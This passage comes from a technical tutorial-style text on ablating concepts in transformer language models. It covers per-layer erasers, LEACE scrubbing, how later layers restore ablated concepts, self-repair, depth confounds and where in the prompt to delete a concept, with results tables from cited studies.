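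This resembles the results for S in Case A, with the artificial vector as the source token. Once the early layers have passed its influence on to other tokens, blocking attention to it in later layers doesn't remove that influence. A researcher might well have started with the late layers, since they attended most to the vector, but blocking any one of them changed little. If she had tried only late cuts, she might have concluded that attention to the vector did not cause the harm.

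Unlike concept ablation, the experiment's attention block hides everything the token carries, not just one concept, and leaves the token's own residual stream intact. When the early layers were blocked, the later layers could still read the full vector. Accuracy recovered anyway, which is good evidence that those later reads do little harm.

Huginn shows the same pattern as the small model does at F. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* deleted the questioned concept either in several stretches of the computation or only in the last one, and 17 of 28 answers survived in both cases. When it deleted ten directions, one answer survived ablation of all the stretches, none survived ablation of the last alone, and 27 survived ablation of only the stretch before it. Comparing only ablations that include the last stretch would have shown nothing about the earlier ones.

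Researchers sometimes have a good reason to ablate everything after a given layer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), which looked for attention heads that take a shortcut past the word "not", disabled all attention modules after a chosen layer for comparison with the logit lens. The logit lens turns a middle layer's vector directly into a word prediction, which amounts to skipping all later layers, so both methods cover the same range. The paper acknowledges that disabling a limited window of layers might have restored more correct answers. A window that starts and ends in the middle is a useful fifth variant because it leaves the layers on both sides intact.

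### What ablating every layer can establish

When a direction is ablated at every layer, no layer can write the concept back along it, so the method tests whether the model depends on that direction, but not where. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used all-layer ablation for this purpose and repeated its test on the second half of its data. Before ablation, 23 of 50 replies in that half asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Ablating the direction reduced this to 5, while ablating a random direction left it at 23. The random ablation did have some effect, since it changed the wording of 44 of the 50 replies. Together with the similar result in the first half, this is strong evidence that the direction matters for this behaviour.

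Even when deleting a direction has a clear effect, it can be unclear what the model needs that direction for. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added vectors to four models' activations to make them describe themselves as more willing to take risks. They then ran the models again while deleting twelve other directions at every layer and token. These directions encoded superficial features, such as instructions to choose large numbers, the format of a rating scale and agreement with questionnaire items. The median effect of the added vectors fell to −11% of its original size, compared with 99% after deleting twelve random directions.

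The vectors themselves contained little of this superficial content. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve directions from the vectors before adding them, about 65% of the effect remained. The models therefore seem to need those directions to turn the added vector into a questionnaire answer. The models may need the directions to express any rating, in which case the ablation disabled their means of answering and reveals little about how they represent risk. The experiment also can't show whether the dependence arises just after the vectors are added or just before the answer.

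### One direction for all layers, or one for each

To ablate several layers, the researcher has to decide which direction to delete at each. She could find the plural direction at layer 15 and delete it at every ablated layer, or find a separate direction for each layer.

A shared direction works only where it overlaps with the concept's direction. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the shared direction and the right direction at some other layer, where 1 means that they are parallel and 0 that they are at right angles. If the concept has strength $s$ there, deleting the shared direction leaves a strength of

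$$s(1 - c^2)$$

along the right one. A similarity of 0.5 sounds substantial, but 75% of the concept remains.

Kocielnik and colleagues computed directions separately at each layer in models with 28 to 34 layers. A direction's similarity to its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers away it was close to that of random directions. They therefore deleted a separate set of directions at each layer and compared directions only within a layer. Averaging each direction over layers before comparing them changed the measured similarities by a factor of about eight.

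The estimated directions may change more from layer to layer than the model's representation does. Each direction is estimated from the difference between two sets of examples, and in layers where the concept is hard to read, other differences between the examples can dominate the estimate. One of the nine kinds of direction that Kocielnik and colleagues studied was much more stable, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. It came from activations averaged over the model's replies, whereas most of the others came from the last token of the prompt. This suggests that the estimation method explains at least part of the change.

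Sampling noise also lowers the similarity between directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* estimated its direction twice at the same layer, using a different half of the data, 50 examples, each time. The two estimates had a similarity of 0.82 when they were differences of averages, but only 0.29 when they came from a regularised classifier. The researcher should make the same comparison before she concludes that a direction changes between layers. If two estimates from the same layer have a similarity of 0.5, a similarity of 0.5 between neighbouring layers is no evidence of change.

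Using one shared direction or a separate direction for each layer can be reasonable, depending on the result. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computed a single direction at layer 40. Deleting it everywhere greatly reduced the behaviour, so it hardly matters whether the direction was wrong for layers 5 or 75. A shared direction also removes only one dimension, which limits unintended damage. But if the ablation had failed, the mismatch between layers would have been an obvious explanation. If deleting a shared direction has no effect, the researcher should repeat the test with a separate direction for each layer before interpreting the null result.

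### Fitting each eraser after the earlier edits

If the researcher finds a separate direction for each layer in the unmodified model and then deletes them all together, each deletion changes the activations that reach later layers. The directions she found for those layers then describe activations that no longer occur.

Suppose layer 1 writes the concept $y$ (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) to the first of two numbers at "fence", and layer 2 copies it from "kids" to the second number. In the unmodified model, the activation after layer 2 is $(y, y)$, so the difference between plural and singular lies along the diagonal, $(1, 1)$. She ablates after layer 1, which removes the first copy, so the activation after layer 2 becomes $(0, y)$. Deleting the diagonal direction from it leaves $(-y/2, y/2)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. If she had found the layer 2 direction after ablating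 at layer 1, it would have been $(0, 1)$, and deleting it would have left $(0, 0)$.

*LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing to deal with this. The procedure works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Run labelled text through the model up to the current layer and fit a LEACE eraser to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser to those activations.
3. Pass the edited activations to the next layer, and fit that layer's eraser to what comes out.

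All the erasers run together during the test. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which used scrubbing to remove speakers' gender from speech recognition models, gives the same reason for fitting the erasers in sequence rather than in parallel: an edit at one layer affects the activations at every later layer.

Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to test whether language models rely on parts of speech. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens from text like each model's training data and evaluated on another four million. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. As a control, they deleted random subspaces of the same size at every layer. They also tried SAL, a simpler eraser that does not adjust for correlations between features. They could not use INLP, because applying it at several layers turns a model's output into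 gibberish.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. Lower values mean better prediction. The last row shows the loss from predicting tokens using only their overall frequency.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
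| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure barely changed the loss, while LEACE more than doubled it in every model. This is good evidence that the models rely on the part-of-speech information that LEACE removes. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information would not force a model to do that badly if it could adapt, so part of the increase must come from activations that the later layers were not trained to handle. The difference between LEACE and SAL supports this explanation. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04, although both remove the same linear information.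 Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of parts of speech.

Unlike the edits described so far, Belrose and colleagues' edit erased the concept from the input to each layer, just after a normalising step. In these models that input is a copy of the residual stream, so the edit does not directly change the stream itself. The layers could not read parts of speech linearly from their inputs, but anything already in the stream could still reach the output. To delete the plural from the stream itself, a researcher has to apply the same procedure after each layer's output.

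It is less clear how much the fitting order matters in practice. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, compared fitting all layers at once with fitting them in order, for edits that make a model's text less toxic. A second model classified 13.3% of the unmodified Gemma2-2B's outputs as toxic. Four versions of the edit reduced this to 4.4–5.8% when all layers were fitted at once, and to 4.1–5.1% when they were fitted in order. In Llama3-8B, fitting in order helped one version and slightly hurt the other. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

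But an ablation test requires removing the concept completely, which reducing toxicity does not. In the example with two numbers, the badly fitted eraser shrank the remaining signal by about 30%. That might be enough to change behaviour, but a new probe could still read the concept without error. For a null result, the researcher should fit the erasers in order and run the refit check at each layer.

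*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) followed this order when it removed two kinds of syntactic information from models for translation and semantic parsing. Fitting in order requires a moderate amount of extra resources. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as much computation for extracting activations as fitting all layers at once. Belrose and colleagues needed up to 500 gigabytes to store intermediate activations, though recomputing them avoids this storage but takes more computing time.

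Comparing first-n ablations takes much less computation than comparing last-n ablations because the erasers are fitted in layer order. The eraser for layer 5, for example, depends on the edits at layers 1 to 4 but not on any later ones. In a model with 32 layers, one pass fits 32 erasers, which cover every first-n ablation. A last-n ablation starts from unmodified activations at a different layer for each $n$, so each one needs its own erasers, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528.

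### Why ablating more layers need not do more damage

The damage need not rise smoothly with $n$. In Case B, first-n ablations of F give outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as $n$ goes from 1 to 4, because the damage changes only when the ablation reaches a layer that writes the concept. A long flat stretch in a plot of damage against $n$ means only that those layers add nothing new along the erased direction.

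Damage can even shrink as $n$ grows, if some layers counteract others. Suppose layer 2 writes the concept to F at strength 1.5 and layer 3, also reading from S, subtracts 0.5, so the normal output is 1. A first-2 ablation deletes the 1.5 but leaves the subtraction in place, so the output is −0.5 and the model favours "is" over "are". A first-3 ablation deletes the result of both steps, so the output is 0, which is closer to normal.

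The effect of editing several passes together also isn't the sum of the effects of editing each one alone. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tested Ouro, a model that runs all of its 48 layers four times, by replacing one concept with another and counting how often the answer changed to match. Editing only the second, third or fourth pass succeeded in 21%, 29% and 25% of cases, and editing all three succeeded in 38%. After an edit in the second pass, later passes often restored the original answer. An edit in the fourth pass had no later pass to undo it, but the answer was usually settled by then, and the edit was too weak to change it. The low success rate in the fourth pass is therefore not evidence that the concept was absent there.

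Each additional edit also adds general damage, so each value of $n$ needs its own random control at the same layers. Jiang ran this control for single-layer ablations in the fine-tuned pretrained models, deleting each layer's own probe direction and then random directions at the same layer. Jiang counted a layer's result as specific to the concept only if deleting the probe direction caused a drop at least three times as large as deleting random directions did.

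Jiang also warns against choosing a single layer because its probe scored highest. Several layers may score almost equally well, so the highest-scoring layer can change from one training run to the next, and the measured damage changes with it. When the analysis needed one layer, Jiang took the earliest whose probe accuracy was within half a percentage point of the best. This rule makes the choice reproducible, but it picks the layer where the concept first becomes readable, which may not be where the model uses it.

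## How later layers restore an ablated concept

When the researcher deletes the plural at "fence" after layer 15, the model still runs 17 more layers before choosing between "are" and "is". If any of them restores the plural or compensates for its absence, the model may answer correctly even though it normally uses the plural from that site. An early deletion leaves more layers that could do this than a late one, so comparing the effects of deletions at different layers can be misleading about where a concept matters.

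### Four routes of recovery

- Reading the concept again: attention in layer 16 or later copies the plural from "kids", as layer 4 did in Case B of the four-layer model.
- Amplifying a leftover copy: the eraser misses a weak copy of the plural along another direction, and a later layer strengthens it.
- Self-repair: other components change what they add to the residual stream, so the preference for "are" falls less than expected.
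- Computing the concept afresh: the vector still holds the facts from which the model worked out the concept, so a later layer works it out again.

Training a new probe at the ablated site can fail to reveal a remaining copy of the concept. If the probe is trained on only a few hundred sentences, it may miss a weak signal among 4,096 dimensions, even though a later layer's weights may already read the direction that carries it.

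The check can also find no trace of a concept that a later layer then computes from other information. Suppose the activation holds two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product, $y = ab$. The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of $y$, so LEACE has nothing to remove and every linear probe performs at chance. But the next MLP can multiply the two numbers and write $y$ along a new direction. Real cases are less tidy. For example, after the plural direction has been removed, the vector at "kids" may still encode which word it is, which implies that the word is plural.

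Self-repair differs from the other routes because it can preserve the model's answer without restoring the concept. The model may still answer "are" even if no probe can detect the plural in any later layer.

### Measuring recovery

To see whether the concept returns, the researcher ablates it after layer $k$ and confirms that a new probe at the site is at chance. She then trains a new probe on the residual stream after each later layer $j$, once with the ablation and once without. A convenient summary is

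$$R(k, j) = \frac{A_k(j) - c}{A(j) - c}$$

where $A(j)$ is normal probe accuracy after layer $j$, $A_k(j)$ is the accuracy there after the ablation at layer $k$, and $c$ is chance. If the probe at layer 20 normally scores 0.95, scores 0.86 after the ablation, and chance is 0.50, then $R$ is 0.8.

Probe accuracy can overstate recovery, because a probe may read a very faint signal without error. The researcher should also measure projection size, the distance between the average plural and singular activations along the concept direction. If accuracy returns to normal but this distance is a tenth of its usual size, the later layers may have too little signal to use.

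The researcher needs a separate direction for each layer here too. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and identified the range of layers around each peak in how well a concept could be separated. The concept's direction at the start of a range had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 with its direction at the end. Two estimates at the same layer, made from different halves of the data, had a similarity of about 0.97 in most of the models checked. Henry made that check where the signal was strongest, so noise may explain some of the low similarity between layers, but probably not most of it. If the researcher tracked only the direction she deleted at layer 15, she could miss a concept that had returned along a different one.

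The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so if a probe scores high at layer 25, an earlier layer may have restored the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore looks for the layer where the probe's score rises most steeply. The same rule applies to a recovery curve. If accuracy jumps between layers 17 and 18 and then stays level, layer 18 is the one to investigate.

To find out how the plural returns, she can repeat the test while blocking attention from "fence" to earlier words in the layers after layer 15. If the plural no longer returns, the later layers were probably copying it from "kids". If it still returns, a copy remained at "fence" or the later layers recomputed it from other information there.

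### Recovery in BERT

Elazar and colleagues ran an early version of this measurement on BERT, which has 12 layers. They used INLP to delete the coarse part of speech after one layer, then trained probes on all later layers. They did this both with the word BERT had to predict visible in the input and with a mask token hiding it.

When the word was visible, deletions in the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy later in the network by only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points, from a normal level above 80%. Deletions in the remaining layers lowered it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. After an early deletion, most of the network was still available to rebuild the property, and the word's identity probably provided enough information to do so. The later layers are less likely to have copied the property from neighbouring words, because the deletion covered every position except BERT's special tokens.

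When the word was hidden, later layers recovered less of the deleted information after early deletions than after late ones. After a deletion at layer 2, probes at later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common category. Later layers can't use a hidden word's identity to recover the information, which may explain why they recovered so little after an early deletion. It doesn't explain why they recovered more after later deletions, and Elazar and colleagues leave that question open.

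They also measured how much each deletion hurt word prediction, compared with deleting random directions.

| | Word visible | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech recovered best after deletion in | First seven layers | Upper layers |
| Word prediction suffered most after deletion at | Layer 11 | Layer 3 and its neighbours, and layer 12 |

When the word was visible, deleting part-of-speech information at layer 11 reduced BERT's accuracy by 41 points. Probes could read parts of speech at every layer, and the deletions that did little harm were largely the ones that later layers reversed, so this drop doesn't show that BERT starts to use parts of speech near the end. When the word was hidden, deletion did the most harm near layer 3, where recovery was poor, and at layer 12, which has no later layers to restore the information.

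The match between the two rows is suggestive, but INLP is imprecise for this comparison. It removed different numbers of directions in different settings, so Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between the two versions. They also found that probe accuracy in later layers was occasionally higher after a deletion, which they take as a sign that INLP removes only an approximation of the property.

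### An exact test in merged models

INLP's imprecision makes it hard to tell how much of the recovery in BERT came from an incomplete deletion. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, avoided this problem by erasing a quantity that can be calculated exactly, although it isn't a concept. Zhu fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers, on different tasks such as coding and safety, and added the weight changes from two of them to the original model. The two changes interfere if their joint effect on an activation differs from the sum of their separate effects:

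$$I = h^{AB} - h^{A} - h^{B} + h^{0}$$

Here $h^{AB}$ is the activation in the merged model, $h^{A}$ and $h^{B}$ are the activations in the models with only one of the two changes, and $h^{0}$ is the activation in the original model. Running all four models on the same prompt gives $I$ directly, so this method doesn't require fitting an eraser, and no copy of the term remains.

Zhu subtracted $I$ at one depth and measured how large it was at the end of the network.

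| Depth of erasure | Final size of the term, relative to normal | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | About none |
| 8 | 0.99 | About none |
| 14 | 0.94 | Reduction in interference |
| 20 | 0.84 | Clear reduction in interference |

After the erasures at depths 3 and 8, the rebuilt term also pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Zhu had predicted a final ratio between 0.3 and 0.95, so the network rebuilt more of the term than expected. The proposed explanation is that the erasure leaves the separate effects of the two weight changes in place, and later layers recompute the interference from them.

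The experiment shows that recovery can depend strongly on depth, but ablated concepts may recover less than interference in a merged model does. Every layer of a merged model contains both weight changes and can produce interference, whereas a model might compute a concept such as grammatical number in only a few layers.

In the depth 20 result, the term returned to 84% of its normal size, but the erasure still clearly affected the output. Zhu also found that the rest of the activation did not return to its normal path even when the term did. A researcher therefore can't assume that a concept with a recovery score of 0.84 has lost only 16% of its influence.

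### Why the deepest ablation often does the most damage

Henry tested how the depth of ablation affects concepts, including negation, certainty and sentiment. The test measured the concept's separation at the final layer, not the model's text. Separation is the distance between the average activations for sentences with and without the concept, relative to the spread within each group. Many concepts separate most clearly in two or more ranges of layers. Henry chose one layer at the end of each range and ablated the concept at every combination of these layers. The test covered 42 cases, each pairing a concept with one of three models.

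In 40 of the 42 cases, the deepest single ablation was the most effective. Henry attributes this to a depth confound rather than to models storing concepts late. The deepest site was always at or next to the last layer, where Henry also measured the outcome, so the model had almost no layers left to restore the concept. Henry had no depth-matched control for this comparison, so the result is consistent with the confound but does not prove it.

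Ablating even the best single site suppressed the concept only partly. Later layers did not fully restore what earlier ablations removed. In 37 of the 42 cases, ablating only the shallower sites reduced separation at the deepest one. The average reduction was 15% in GPT-2 XL, 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 40% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Ablating all the sites together should make later layers less able to restore the concept. In Qwen2.5-7B, this suppressed the concept more than ablating the best single site in 13 of 16 cases. In the other two models, it did so in none of 26 cases. The fitting problem from the previous section may explain this, since Henry found every direction in the unmodified model. The data can't distinguish this explanation from a real difference between the models.

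A further experiment did control for depth. Henry had expected a concept to be easiest to ablate just after its direction stops changing from layer to layer. Ablating layers chosen on this basis suppressed the concept more than ablating a single control layer in 94.5% of 382 cases, by an average of 42 percentage points. But Henry had ablated 2.57 chosen layers on average, and the deepest was far beyond the control layer. When each chosen layer had its own control at a similar depth, ablating the chosen layers suppressed the concept more in only 53.3% of 493 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The original advantage came mostly from ablating more layers and ablating later ones.

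The effect of depth may vary between models, so a correction estimated in one model may not suit another. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry reports that once the concept had formed, the layer hardly affected suppression in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models but affected it more in Qwen and Gemma models. The first group is older and has a different design, so it is unclear what causes the difference.

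### Self-repair without the concept returning

Researchers have mostly studied self-repair by ablating components, such as attention heads, rather than concepts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the correct next word's score with the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that score without passing through other components. If replacing the output of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

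Researchers found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the model's final vector by a number proportional to its length before the model predicts a word. Ablating a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the other components' contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. Suppose the length falls from 10 to 9.8 and the other components contribute 15 to the correct word's score. Their contribution grows by about 2%, or 0.3, even though their outputs haven't changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they describe the number as a rough indication.

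Another part of the recovery comes from components that normally offset the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct word's score and a later neuron, reacting to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general pattern. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the answer. With signal strength $\lambda$, where 1 is normal and 0 means no signal, they describe a later component's contribution as

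$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In the example above, $\gamma$ is −0.7. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well. If a backup switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that later components oppose the signal all along and that ablation removes this opposition, at least for this task and for components that Ahmad and colleagues selected because they promote or suppress words for true and false.

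Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. That figure is a share of the change in selected components' contributions to one kind of answer, so it does not contradict the earlier 30%, which is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text.

If compensation works this way, a small drop in the output can be an accurate measurement rather than an underestimate. In the example with the head and the neuron, the head's direct effect is 1, but its net contribution to the normal model is 0.3, which the ablation measures correctly. The researcher has to decide whether she wants to know the direct effect or the net contribution.

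### Does compensation depend on what was removed?

A network might also recover from any disturbance of a certain size, whatever information it removes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers that combine attention and Mamba blocks. They replaced a block's output with its average, which shifts the residual stream by a vector. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in that vector and applied the result at the same place. The shuffled vector has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.

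For single blocks in the smallest model, the average effects of the real and shuffled shifts on accuracy differed by only 0.016 percentage points, while removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. The test did detect a difference in a classifier with only attention blocks, where removing a block could lower accuracy by 4.2 points more than the shuffled shift did.

Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This suggests that when only one block is missing, the remaining blocks compensate for much of the loss. As a control, applying shuffled shifts to the same six blocks while preserving the alignment between them lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects. So some of the compensation depends only on the size and alignment of the disturbance, but much of it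 depends on content. The evidence was weaker for pairs of blocks, since only one of the four pairs with the strongest interaction lost more accuracy than its aligned control could explain.

These are vision models, and removing a block is a much cruder edit than deleting a concept, so the numbers may not apply to language models. The control is still useful there, because deleting a random direction often moves an activation much less than deleting a concept direction does. Henry notes that a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions has an average squared overlap of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random deletion may do no harm simply because it changes almost nothing. A second control should shift the activation by the same distance as the concept deletion, but in a random direction.

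### Correcting a layer profile

A layer profile plots the damage to the output against the layer of the ablation. Suppose a concept is equally important after every layer of a 32-layer model, and each later layer repairs 10% of the remaining damage. An ablation after layer $k$ then leaves

$$0.9^{\,32-k}$$

of the original damage at the output. This is 0.04 for layer 2, 0.17 for layer 15 and 0.81 for layer 30. The profile rises steeply, but only because later ablations leave fewer layers for repair.

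Dividing the damage by the share that was not recovered would be a tempting correction, but Zhu's result at depth 20 shows that the two need not be proportional. There are safer options:

- Measure at a fixed distance. The researcher records the damage four layers after every ablation instead of at the output. In the example above it is always $0.9^4$, or 0.66, so the false trend disappears. She needs something to measure inside the network, such as the strength of the direction that favours "are" over "is", and the method works only where that direction already exists.
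- Keep the concept deleted. She ablates after every layer from $k$ to the last, and then again starting one layer later. In the second run, layer $k+1$ can still read the concept at "fence", so the difference in damage estimates how much that reading matters. If the final prediction depends directly on the concept, both runs may do the maximum damage and show no difference.
- Match the comparison. When she compares two sets of layers, they should contain the same number of layers at similar depths, as in Henry's second control.
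- Control the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding replacement with zero, which changes the vector's length most, or holding the normalising factor at its original value during the ablation.

Even if the concept stays deleted at "fence", components that do not need it can still carry out self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding such backups by ablating each candidate component twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main components for the task. Ablating a dormant backup has a large effect only after the main components are gone. The same comparison could work if the concept is deleted instead of the main components. If ablating a head in layer 20 matters only when the plural is missing after layer 15, that head is probably part of the repair.

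Whichever correction she uses, the researcher should report the recovery curve alongside the damage. If ablating the plural at "fence" after layer 15 leaves the answer unchanged, but the plural has returned there by layer 18, the result shows at most that the model can do without the plural at that token for those few layers. It is weak evidence about whether the model uses the plural from "fence" later.

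## Choosing the token positions

So far the researcher has deleted the plural only at "fence", the last token of her prompt. This is the usual choice because the model predicts the next word from the final vector at that position. Anything that influences the choice between "are" and "is" has to reach that position by the last layer, but in earlier layers it can be at other tokens. *KVComm* (2025) removed the vectors of individual tokens, one layer at a time, while Llama-3.1-8B answered social science questions. The importance of each token varied between layers, and the last token mattered most only in later layers.

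The last token is also a good place to detect a concept. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used probes on three models to separate true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Probes on the last token scored between 0.957 and 0.983. Averaging the vectors of all relevant tokens lowered the score slightly for truthfulness and made no significant difference for sentiment. A high score at the last token therefore doesn't mean the concept is found only there. Sadeghi and Becker note that sentiment is spread over the whole review.

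Researchers often choose positions by convention, as Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one study they cite, researchers read only the final position before the answer, and in another they read eight evenly spaced positions. Torrielli and colleagues instead read every token of their transcripts, using a tool that describes activations in English. In models trained to conceal a secret word, the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Deleting the word only at the last token would leave it readable at many other positions.

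The last token may also hold only the information needed to answer the current question. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then change some of those contents, and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the prompt was in Box 1. Probes that predicted which box held each object stayed below 30% accuracy. A researcher looking at that token for the contents of Box 5 would find little, even if the model could list them when asked about Box 5.

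### The word itself or a word nearby

The earlier token that matters can be hard to guess. After the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model has to leave the jar out of its answer. Tang and colleagues used a probe to read the removal at both "jar" and "2", and it was more accurate at "2". They then deleted the probe's directions at one of these tokens, one layer at a time. In early layers, deleting them at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, but deleting them at "2" did not.

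This suggests the model suppresses the jar everywhere rather than removing it from a particular box. Tang and colleagues tested this by telling the model to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B then wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases. The null result at "2" would be weak evidence on its own, since deleting a probe's directions once may leave other copies of the information, but this successful prediction makes it more convincing.

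For instructions that put an object into a box, however, the deletion worked at the box number and, to a lesser extent, at the object. So even within one task, the right token depends on which information the researcher wants to delete.

### Sentiment at commas

A model can also copy a concept to a token whose own meaning is unrelated to it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) reports this effect, which the researchers first noticed in GPT-2 small on short film reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads copied sentiment from the review's adjective and verb to the second "movie", and later heads read it both from there and from the original words.

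They then asked Pythia-2.8b to label real one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They found the sentiment direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it between positive and negative texts has the greatest effect on the answer. The table shows how much the model's performance fell when they deleted this direction. The logit difference is how much higher the model scores the correct label than the wrong one.

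| Edit | Drop in accuracy | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, every token and layer | 38 points | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18 points | 18% |
| Whole comma vector replaced by the average comma | 19 points | 17% |
| Random directions, every token | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Deleting the direction everywhere lowered accuracy to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Deleting it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, even though commas express no sentiment. Measured by logit difference, though, the commas account for only about a quarter of the total effect.

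Replacing the whole comma vector did about as much damage as deleting only the sentiment direction from it, so commas seem to contribute little else to this task. The random control shows that the choice of direction matters, but it doesn't test the choice of tokens. To test that, a researcher could delete the sentiment direction at the same number of other words.

Tigges and colleagues also compared commas with the phrases before them. They gave Pythia-2.8b stories in which one person hates parties, another loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model chooses between "excited" and "nervous". They used activation patching to insert activations from a version with the preferences reversed.

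| Activations replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase before the comma, comma unchanged | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

Tigges and colleagues froze the model's attention during this test, keeping the original weights and replacing only the values. An attention head's weights determine how much it reads from each token, and its values are what it reads. Both depend on the vectors at those tokens, so changing a comma's vector could also change how much later tokens read from it. The model might then stop attending to the comma, and the test would miss information that normally passes through it.

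Freezing attention measures how much information the model normally gets from the comma, but not how well it could perform without the comma. In an ordinary ablation, heads can shift their attention from the comma to "hates", which may reduce the damage. A researcher can freeze attention to find out which route the information usually takes, or leave it free to test whether the model depends on that route.

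Punctuation also mattered more, relative to the phrases before it, when the prompt contained more irrelevant text. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, such as one about the person's hat, and divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the full stops became more important or the phrases less so. Either way, a token that hardly matters in a short test prompt may matter in a longer one.

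It is unclear how widely this finding applies. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then zeroed either the vectors of all full stops and question marks or all the other vectors, one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if the first edit ruins performance, and sufficient if performance survives the second. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

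Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also seem to contradict each other. At layer 4 of GPT-2, performance was high when Chauhan and colleagues left only the question mark intact, but low when they zeroed only the full stops, which also left the question mark intact. Performance gradually fell as they restored more of the other tokens, and they suggest that these tokens dilute the question mark's information. Setting whole vectors to zero may also have distorted the results.

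Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that removing articles, commas and other minor tokens lowered scores on two benchmarks, even when the removed tokens were irrelevant. This fits the idea that such tokens carry context, but the evidence is less direct because removing tokens changes the text itself.

### Deleting a concept from the text or from the answer position

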